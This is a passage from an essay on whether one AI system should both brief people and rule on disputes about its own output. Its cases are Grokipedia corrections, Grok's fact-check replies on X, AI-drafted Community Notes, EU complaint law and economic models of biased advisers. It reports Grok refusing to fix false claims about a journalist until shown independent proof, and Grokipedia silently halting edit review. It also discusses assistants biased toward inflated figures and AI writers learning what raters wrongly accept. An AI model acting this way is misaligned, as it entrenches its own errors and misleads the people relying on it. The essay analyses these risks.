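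The journalist Charlie Savage tried to get the Grokipedia article about him corrected. It described articles that didn't exist and events that never happened, and he had listed these errors on his blog. Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* how a reader with experience of editing Wikipedia asked Grok to check his post and fix the article. Grok refused, calling the request too vague and the evidence weak because Savage had published it himself and might be trying to counter criticism.

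Savage thought this a reasonable general policy, but it required him to prove that an imaginary article was never published, which no independent source is likely to confirm. He found a way to disprove one claim, that a critic had accused him on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. The agreement did not exist until 19 August. The reader asked again about that claim alone and included a Justice Department press release that showed the date.

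This time Grok deleted the claim. It also called Savage's blog post reliable because he was the subject of the article, which had been a reason to distrust the post the first time. Savage eventually got Grok to fix or remove most of the false claims, so a system that rules on its own text can correct it. But Grok had published the claims without any real source and then required independent evidence to remove them, and it took a professional reporter and a practised editor to find some. A human editor might simply have asked where the original claim came from.

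### When the reviewer stops

Grokipedia later stopped reviewing anyone's suggested corrections. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after 24 April 2026. In August, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. The median decision time in the system's first months had been about three minutes.

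To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson submitted an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. It joined the queue along with the same suggestion from other readers. Spam didn't explain the stoppage either, since 97% of the submissions were tagged as factual updates and the system had been approving about three-quarters of those. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that none had changed.

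The log also mislabelled many accepted edits as "rejected". On 14 March the company seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia, and the software relabelled edits when it could no longer find the passages they were attached to. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week, and nine of them now appeared as rejected, although their content still seemed to be in the article. This looks like a software fault, and it did not necessarily reverse any corrections, but it makes the log an unreliable record of what Grok decided and how often it accepts challenges.

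An uncorrected error in Grokipedia can also spread through AI systems' answers. According to an analysis that DiResta and Robertson cite, AI systems had cited the site about 356,000 times by March 2026. That is far fewer than Wikipedia's 25 million citations, but people who read those answers may never learn that a claim came from an article nobody could correct.

Grok resumed rechecking Grokipedia articles and processing readers' suggestions in late September, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, confirmed the restart in November. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in the article about himself, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Another article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's article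 about him had no errors, though it was an eighth as long and so had less room for them.

### Replies that work like verdicts

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and Grok answers in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These replies only inform readers, so the post stays up and people can keep arguing about it.

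Readers still give the answers weight. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a 2024 paper by DeVerna and colleagues, reported a less encouraging result. In that experiment, human-written fact-checks helped people judge headlines, but ChatGPT's did not. The results may differ because the newer models are better or because of what people saw.

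Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, outside X, did about as well as the humans. The gap almost disappeared in a September 2026 revision of the study, which used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren give the revision's figures as 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

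Grok may be about as good as a professional at this task, but professionals disagree with each other on two posts in five. Many of these disagreements are presumably about how to classify a partly true claim. A more accurate model wouldn't remove the need for appeals in such cases, because competent judges would still disagree.

Someone who dislikes Grok's answer can ask Perplexity for a second opinion. The two bots gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. Nothing determines which answer prevails when they conflict. People seem to choose a bot by party, since users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

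In the experiment, Republicans and Democrats also responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. People's trust in an AI's ruling therefore depends partly on whose AI it is. An assembly could have the same difficulty if some members distrusted the company that made its assistant, and showing them that the assistant is usually right might not overcome that distrust. Letting both sides choose who hears appeals would address it more directly.

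Grok's replies have less influence over public debate than the number of requests suggests. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Most replies informed the person who asked and few others. Someone whose post Grok wrongly called false would usually suffer little, but would have no procedure for getting the reply changed if thousands of people saw it.

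### Notes that AI drafts and people approve

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A simple majority wouldn't achieve this, because one political side could outvote the other. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe the statistical model that X uses instead. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

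*m* + *g* + *h* + (*v* × *s*)

where *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, *h* is the note's helpfulness score, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The software works out viewpoints from how people have rated past notes, without asking about their politics. It then finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and *h* has to be high enough for X to show the note.

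Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of +1 call a note helpful (1), ten with a viewpoint of −1 call it unhelpful (0), and, for simplicity, *m* and *g* are zero. The first group's ratings require *h* + *s* = 1, and the second group's require *h* − *s* = 0, so *h* and *s* are both 0.5. The average rating is 0.9, but the note's helpfulness score is 0.5 because the formula attributes the rest of its support to its slant. A note that both groups called helpful would score 1. The real system adds further rules and pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, but it is designed with the same aim.

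Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes. A new AI writer must first pass automatic quality checks on 50 test notes. After that, its daily limit depends on how human raters have rated its earlier notes. The rating form labels notes written by AI.

The biggest AI writer of Community Notes is X's own. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed between 2 and 29 June 2026. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts showing a note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones. X showed 86% more notes each day, from all writers, in September 2026 than a year earlier.

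Miller and colleagues work for the company, but an outside analysis of earlier public data also found that AI notes did well. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Most notes of either kind never got enough ratings for a decision. Among those that did, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. AI and human writers were not covering the same posts, so these figures don't show that AI would do better on any given post.

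In this split arrangement, the AI informs, and people with different views decide whether the public sees its notes. No single person, and no model, can approve a note. Contributors who disagree with a note can rate it unhelpful or write their own, visible to other raters, arguing that the post is not misleading.

### The filters before the vote

The raters can only judge the notes that reach them, and X's writer makes many decisions before that point. A model first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and drops most of the others. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and may draft notes. Other AI models, called *rejectors*, then filter the drafts.

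One rejector is a version of Grok trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating mistakes. A third checks screenshots of the post and the cited sources to confirm, for instance, that an old photograph matches the one in the post. In the largest stream of posts in June, the writer considered 116,599 posts, drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981, of which X showed 946. So for most posts with a draft, an AI decided that no volunteer would see the draft.

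After notes are submitted, another model checks their ratings every minute and deletes those it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues' reason is that volunteers have limited time, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for X to show a note.

When a rejector wrongly discards a draft, nobody learns that there was anything to challenge, just as when the assembly's assistant leaves an objection out of its summary. But on X, people and other AI writers can propose their own notes on the same post. About 30% of noted posts have only human-written notes, which suggests that people often fill the gaps. SpaceXAI has also published the code and prompts for X's writer, so outsiders can inspect the filters. The rejectors' decisions would be much harder to contest if every proposed note had to pass through them.

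Training the writer to please raters also carries a risk, because the writer can learn what raters wrongly accept, just as debaters can when trained against a judge. Miller and colleagues count a note as a success when raters approve it, so their figures don't measure whether the notes are true. Requiring agreement between opposed groups makes one-sided flattery less useful, but it offers little protection against an error that both sides find plausible.

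Volunteers can also influence what the AI writes. In February 2026, X introduced *collaborative notes*, which Grok drafts and then revises after contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Revisions based on suggestions generally made the notes more helpful, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim helped most. Grok was more likely to adopt factual corrections and added context than opinions about whether a note was appropriate.

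This resembles Grokipedia in that a model decides which suggestions to adopt, but contributors can still vote down the result. Collaborative notes reached the public less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of raters. Collaborative notes also mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, and those posts may have been harder cases.

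### What waiting for agreement costs

Most posts that people question never get a note. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that X users asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Contributors wrote a note on 15.6% of them, and X displayed a note on 3.3%, or about one post for every 30 Grok answers. Even among posts that Grok judged false, X displayed a note on only 7.0%.

Notes also arrive late. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, while the notes that X displayed appeared a median of 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. In Bobek and colleagues' data from a year earlier, the median wait between a post and its first helpful note was 21 hours. A misleading post can reach most of its audience in that time.

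Disagreement can prevent notes from appearing as well as delay them. Bobek and colleagues found that political posts had about 29% lower odds of getting a helpful note than other posts, after adjusting for popularity and other characteristics. People who usually disagree are presumably least likely to agree about politics, so the rule may leave posts without notes where false claims do the most damage.

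Under a separate rule, X shows a note only if it says a post is misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked them helpful more often than critical notes. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true about half the time. Someone whose accurate post is doubted can therefore get confirmation from Grok within a minute, but never from Community Notes.

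If the assembly required supporters and opponents of the barrier to agree before it settled a fact, it might never resolve the dispute over the 40%, though an assembly can tolerate an open question. On X, when people don't agree on a correction, the original post stays up without one. The harm a consensus rule does depends largely on what people see while the dispute is unresolved.

Grok's quick replies could fill this gap while the volunteers deliberate, but they may also draw people away from the slower system. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that Community Notes requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline in proposed notes and suspected that people were using Grok instead,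 but they had no evidence that Grok caused the decline.

Bobek and colleagues concluded that Grok and Community Notes complement each other. After adjusting for other differences between posts, they found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Hou, because Grok could discourage volunteers across the whole platform without having a larger effect on the posts people ask it about. Community Notes depends on volunteers to review what the AI proposes, so a decline in ratings would weaken its ability to reject bad notes even if AI writers kept up the supply of notes.

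### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the judge

Community Notes offers better ways to challenge an AI than Grokipedia does, but who makes the final ruling can't explain the whole difference. A note is a few sentences about one post, and an encyclopedia article may run to thousands of words. Community Notes publishes its data and scoring code, while Grokipedia's log was unreliable. The products also used different versions of Grok at different times, and nobody has run the same disputed claims through all three and checked the results against the truth.

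Grokipedia's five-month stoppage is weak evidence against combining the roles, because the company could have switched off a separate model for reviewing suggestions just as easily. It could also switch off Community Notes. Grokipedia's readers lacked someone outside the company's control who had to answer them, which Sion and April would call managerial independence.

A better test would change only the judge. The company could send a random half of the suggested edits to Grok and the rest to another company's model or to human editors, with the same evidence and deadline. Independent researchers could then check which judge made more errors and how many people appealed each one's rulings.

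### The European rule on complaints

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires larger online platforms to let users appeal certain moderation decisions, such as removing a post, reducing its visibility or suspending an account. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and the platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong.

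Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It doesn't stop a platform from using AI to make the original decision, sort the complaints or draft the replies, and it doesn't require a different model or employee to handle the complaint. Human supervision of the appeal is a weaker safeguard than the separation of functions that § 554(d) imposes on American agencies.

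Under Article 21 of the Act, a user who loses can then go to an out-of-court dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent of the platforms. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to accept its decision. Users can also still go to court. These options come closer than a review by the platform's own staff to having someone else reconsider the ruling.

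The complaints rule protects users whose posts a platform restricts, so it would help only some of the people in the three Grok cases. If X removed a post because an AI had judged it illegal, the author could use the rule. The author of a post with a context note under it might not be able to, because a note doesn't clearly count as a restriction. Someone in Savage's position probably couldn't use the rule against Grokipedia, because its articles are the company's own. The best-known legal protection against automated rulings may therefore not cover the system that both writes the articles and rules on disputes about them.

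The assembly could adopt a stronger rule that lets a member who disputes the assistant's ruling on the 40% appeal to two other members and a hydrologist, who could change it. This panel would need the flood records, the study and time to read them, as well as the assistant's explanation of its ruling. Since people tend to read less of the evidence once they have an explanation, the panel should see the evidence before the ruling.

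## The case for letting one system do both

The simplest argument for letting the assistant rule on factual disputes is that nobody else is as well informed. It has gone through every report it could find on the other town's floods, including those it left out of the briefing. Two members and a hydrologist could spend an afternoon on the appeal over the 40% and would probably still know less about those floods than the assistant does.

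American courts accept a version of this argument for their own judges. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, explains that a judge who comes to think badly of a defendant during a trial can stay on the case, because the opinion came from evidence the judge was supposed to hear. In a 1994 decision, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's remark that "Impartiality is not gullibility." When a party asks a federal judge to withdraw for bias, that same judge rules on the request, partly because a colleague would not know the background.

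The Strasbourg court took the opposite view on Belgium's investigating judge, treating his knowledge of the file as a reason not to let him try the case. An AI informer's knowledge is also easier to hand over than a human judge's, because organisers can copy its sources, searches and notes to another model in seconds. If that model also runs its own search, the informer has little advantage left.

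### When advice loses more than a biased ruling

Economists have an argument for letting the better-informed party decide even if that party is biased. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared handing a decision to a better-informed person with merely taking that person's advice. He found that handing it over is better as long as the two sides' interests don't differ too much relative to the less informed side's uncertainty. This is because a biased expert's advice can lose so much information that a decision based on it is worse than the one the expert would have made.

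Ottaviani (2000) works through the standard example in *The Economics of Advice*. The true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (a *uniform* state), and the loss from a decision is the square of its error (*quadratic loss*). The expert knows the true value and wants a decision higher than it by a fixed amount, the *bias*. The expert's advice is *cheap talk*, meaning that it is free to give, binds nobody and can't be checked.

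Suppose the barrier could have cut damage by anything from 0% to 100%. The assistant knows the true figure, but its training has rewarded it for getting groups to adopt figures 10 percentage points too high, a bias of 0.1. If the assistant rules, the official figure is always 10 points too high, and the cost is 0.1², or 0.010. (The model allows figures above 100%.)

If the assistant only advises, the members can't rely on any exact figure it gives. If they believed it, it would add 10 points, and if they subtracted 10 points, it would add more. They can believe only vague messages, and with a 10-point bias there are just two. The assistant reports "low" when the true figure is below 30% and "high" when it is above. Members who hear "low" settle on 15%, the middle of that range, and members who hear "high" settle on 65%. The dividing line is 30% because, when the true figure is 30%, the assistant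 wants members to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message.

The average loss from relying on this advice is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the assistant rule. If the true figure is 40%, for example, the assistant would rule that it is 50%, but its advice would lead the members to 65%.

With a bias of 0.3, the assistant can't credibly report even "low" or "high". The members ignore it and choose 50%, which gives an average squared error of 0.083. If the assistant ruled instead, the squared error would be 0.3², or 0.090, so the members now do slightly better without it. The two errors are equal at a bias of about 0.289.

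Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the expert usually makes the less informed side worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That counts against letting a panel strike down the assistant's rulings, at least if the panel has no information of its own.

Limiting the expert's choices can work better. Ottaviani describes the economist Bengt Holmström's solution, which lets the expert decide but rules out the highest values. With a bias of 0.3, barring the assistant from any figure above 70% would cut the average loss from its rulings from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the loss if the members decided alone. But the members have to know the size and direction of the bias to set the limit.

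### What changes when members can check

The assembly's assistant may not fit this model, because its errors may not be strategic. Suppose it overestimates by 10 points and reports what it computes. Members who know this can subtract 10 and get the right figure, so advice causes no loss, while a ruling still causes a loss of 0.010. Members who don't know will adopt the inflated figure whether the assistant advises or rules, because, as Ottaviani points out, someone who follows advice blindly has in effect handed over the decision.

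The result also changes if the informer can show evidence that others can check. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies this case. Suppose the assistant has flood records that prove the true figure, and the members know it has them. If it shows nothing, they can assume the figure is 0%, because an assistant that favours high figures would have shown any higher figure. So an assistant whose records prove a cut of only 10% is better off showing them, and the same reasoning applies to every other figure. The members therefore learn the truth, and they again lose less by taking advice than by accepting a ruling.

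This works only if the members know what evidence to expect. If they have never heard of the rainfall records, they won't be suspicious when the briefing omits those records. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a sophisticated, well-informed decider may not need rival informers like the opposed consultants in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. They also concluded that a naive or poorly informed decider can't generally rely on rivalry alone.

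Other economists have found cases in which advice is better even without checkable evidence. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) say in *Communication Breakdown* that it can be better when nobody is sure how the expert is biased. Most AI assistants are closer to that case than to one with a known, fixed bias. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) found in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* that advice may often be better when the expert also has to work to gather the information.

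People also seem to get more out of advice than the simplest theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had 466 people play managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both players earned most from the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The researchers set the chance of this conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%. The manager could listen to the worker and then choose a project, or let the worker choose from all the projects or only those the manager allowed.

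Managers kept the decision 63% to 71% of the time. Workers usually told the truth when interests agreed, but they disclosed a conflict at most 12% of the time. Workers who had full freedom to choose were not much kinder, taking their own favourite project in about 75% to 87% of conflicts. In rounds where the researchers imposed one arrangement or the other, keeping the decision earned managers significantly more when the chance of conflict was 40%, but made no significant difference at 25% or 60%.

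An assistant might similarly be reliable on most questions and slanted on a few. Members then lose little by keeping the decision, provided they can find out where the assistant is slanted.

### People who overrule a better judge

All these models assume that people use advice sensibly. If they don't, letting them rule on factual disputes can make decisions less accurate, however honest the assistant is.

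In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most used systems far weaker than today's. The AI is now the better judge on many more questions, which probably makes such losses more common.

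Overruling a good judge is risky. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no disputes, and members overrule it 20 times. Even if they catch all ten of its mistakes, they also reverse ten correct rulings, leaving 90 correct. If they overrule it eight times, at least five of those rulings must be mistakes for accuracy to improve.

People often fail that test. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override a statistical algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. People also defer at the wrong times, as participants without feedback did in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

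Sometimes a model's knowledge never reaches the person using it. In a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, language models working alone from written medical cases identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same cases identified one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them. But the models working alone had the full case description, while the people had to decide what to tell them. An assistant that rules on a dispute would have a similar difficulty if the chair described the member's objection badly.

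This is good evidence for letting an AI rule on some factual disputes, but that AI doesn't have to be the one that wrote the briefing. Nearly all these studies compare an AI with a person. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was a far better judge than people, although it had written none of the arguments. An assembly can therefore have an accurate AI judge without combining the roles, unless its assistant is much better than any other model it could use.

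### Mediators who may later decide

There is experimental evidence that people behave better when the person helping them resolve a dispute will also decide it if they can't agree. A *mediator* helps two sides reach their own agreement, while an *arbitrator* decides for them. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, randomly assigned people at a community mediation centre to one of three procedures. If mediation produced no agreement, the hearing ended under the first procedure, the mediator became the arbitrator under the second, and a new person who had not attended the mediation arbitrated under the third.

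People whose mediator might later arbitrate did more problem-solving and were less hostile and competitive than people in ordinary mediation. People who expected someone other than the mediator to arbitrate fell in between. Mediators who knew that someone else would arbitrate were less involved than mediators in the other two groups.

McGillicuddy and colleagues attributed these results to the motives each procedure created. People have an incentive to seem reasonable in front of someone who may soon rule on their case, and a mediator who will have to rule has an incentive to pay attention. An assembly might get the same benefit if two members arguing about a fact knew that the assistant would settle it if they couldn't.

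But good behaviour in the session doesn't make the eventual ruling accurate. Someone who expects the mediator to rule may also hide a weakness they would otherwise have admitted. For example, a member might not tell the assistant that the dry years explain only part of the fall in damage.

The mediators also had no claim of their own at stake, since they would have ruled between two neighbours, whereas the assistant would rule between a member and its own briefing. The experiment therefore gives some support for letting an assistant rule when two members dispute a figure that one of them brought in, but much less for letting it defend the 40%. The lower involvement of mediators who wouldn't arbitrate is also a human problem, and an assistant can write the briefing without knowing who will rule.

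### Impartiality as one value among several

Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should be judge in their own case "a misleading half-truth". The maxim seems to rule out letting one system do both jobs, without any experiments. But he argues that impartiality, though valuable, competes with expertise, cost, the independence of institutions and their motivation to act. American public law often gives up impartiality for one of these. For example, legislators set their own pay and often draw the boundaries of their own districts, and courts decide how far their own powers extend.

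In some cases, no impartial judge exists. Someone has to have the last word, and whoever has it also rules on the limits of their own authority. A separate judge may have a different bias. James Landis, who defended the combined powers of American agencies in the 1930s, argued that sending their cases to the courts would replace the agencies' bias with the outdated political views of older judges. The assembly has the same problem if its hydrologist has spent a career designing flood barriers.

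In other cases, an impartial judge exists but costs too much. Vermeule's example is a local tennis tournament, which may have referees only for the last rounds. In earlier rounds, each player calls the balls that land on their own side of the net. Each has a reason to be fair, because the other can retaliate with bad calls. Vermeule adds that this restraint is fragile, and that self-serving calls increase as the match goes on.

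The assembly could copy the tournament by letting the assistant settle small disputes and calling in the hydrologist only for those that might change the vote. But the tournament's players call their own lines, and fear of retaliation keeps them fair. The assembly's members don't rule on disputes, so no similar fear would keep the assistant fair.

Vermeule advises asking how much an extra precaution would add to the existing ones, and whether a different precaution would be less burdensome than a new judge. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, delegates worried that a majority in Congress might expel its opponents. James Madison proposed requiring a two-thirds vote rather than giving the decision to someone else, and the convention agreed. An assembly could similarly let the assistant rule on factual disputes, but reopen any dispute in which the assistant upholds its own figure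 if a quarter of the members ask.

His argument shows that the maxim alone can't settle the question, but it doesn't show that combining the roles is better. Two of the values he weighs against impartiality hardly apply to an assistant, which has no independence to protect from a rival institution and doesn't need a personal stake to act. Cost also matters less when the separate judge is another model instead of a salaried official.

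### Deciders without their experts

American administrative lawyers make the more practical complaint that separating functions can leave decision-makers without help from the people who understand the subject. Shulman (1981), in *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications*, discusses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. Its commissioners could not privately consult the agency's own staff about licence applications, even though the Administrative Procedure Act exempts first-time licences from that restriction.

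After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules limiting contact between its commissioners and staff were "unnecessarily stringent". The presidential commission's chief counsel blamed the rules in part for poor communication that interfered with the agency's ability to protect the public. Another inquiry found that the rules cut the agency's commissioners off from the employees who knew most about safety questions in particular cases.

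The Environmental Protection Agency tried a looser arrangement for some first-time permits. At a hearing on a water permit for the Seabrook nuclear plant, it told its staff not to argue for any result. Because they had stayed neutral, staff members could later advise the agency's head on the decision. An environmental group objected that the staff should have fought for the environment, but it lost in court. An assembly might use an assistant in much the same way, except that the Seabrook staff only advised the official who made the decision.

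Private advice still has the drawback that the other parties can't answer it. As Shulman notes, outside parties have useful knowledge too, yet in 1976 Congress barred them from private contact with the officials deciding a formal case.

The nuclear commissioners couldn't talk to their experts, and letting the experts decide was only one way to solve this. A separate judge in the assembly could question the assistant in front of everyone about the 40% figure, including which studies it had rejected and why, and then rule. The judge would get the assistant's expertise, and the member who objected could respond to what the assistant said.

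### Disputes one system can settle

The remaining advantages of using one system for both are mostly speed and cost. People can take too long to agree, as with the corrections on X that arrived hours late or never appeared. An assistant that already has the sources open can rule in seconds. But a second model is nearly as fast, so the saving is large only compared with people.

Suppose the assistant would get 10 of every 100 rulings wrong, and a separate judge with its own search would get 6 wrong. If the judge is a panel of people that costs €300 per dispute, the assembly pays €30,000 to avoid four errors, or €7,500 per error. If the judge is another model that costs €2 per dispute, the assembly pays €50 per error avoided. Avoiding an error about the year the other town finished its barrier isn't worth €7,500 and may not be worth €50. Avoiding an error about the 40% could be worth far more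 than €7,500 if the error would change the vote on a barrier that costs millions.

One system can therefore reasonably do both jobs when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and when any member could confirm the answer in a minute. Dates, sums, quotations and the contents of a document usually qualify. Who rules on these disputes matters less, because anyone can check the ruling. The 40% doesn't qualify, because it depends on an estimate that nobody in the room can confirm, and the assistant has already committed to a figure.

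A large number of disputes is a weaker reason for combining the roles than it seems. A platform with 10,000 complaints a day can't give each one a human hearing, but people can check a random sample of the rulings. If they check 200 and find ten wrong, the overall error rate is probably between about 3% and 9%, and the platform can decide whether that is acceptable. AI training involves even more rulings, but saving money is a poor reason to let a model grade itself, because the model learns from every mistaken grade, as it did in Zhou's experiment.

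The chair may also need an immediate answer to a question that does matter. The assistant could then give a provisional ruling so that the discussion can continue, as long as someone else reviews it before the vote. The chair should announce that the ruling is provisional and keep the member's objection beside the figure, because people who have reasoned from 40% for hours may find it hard to give up.
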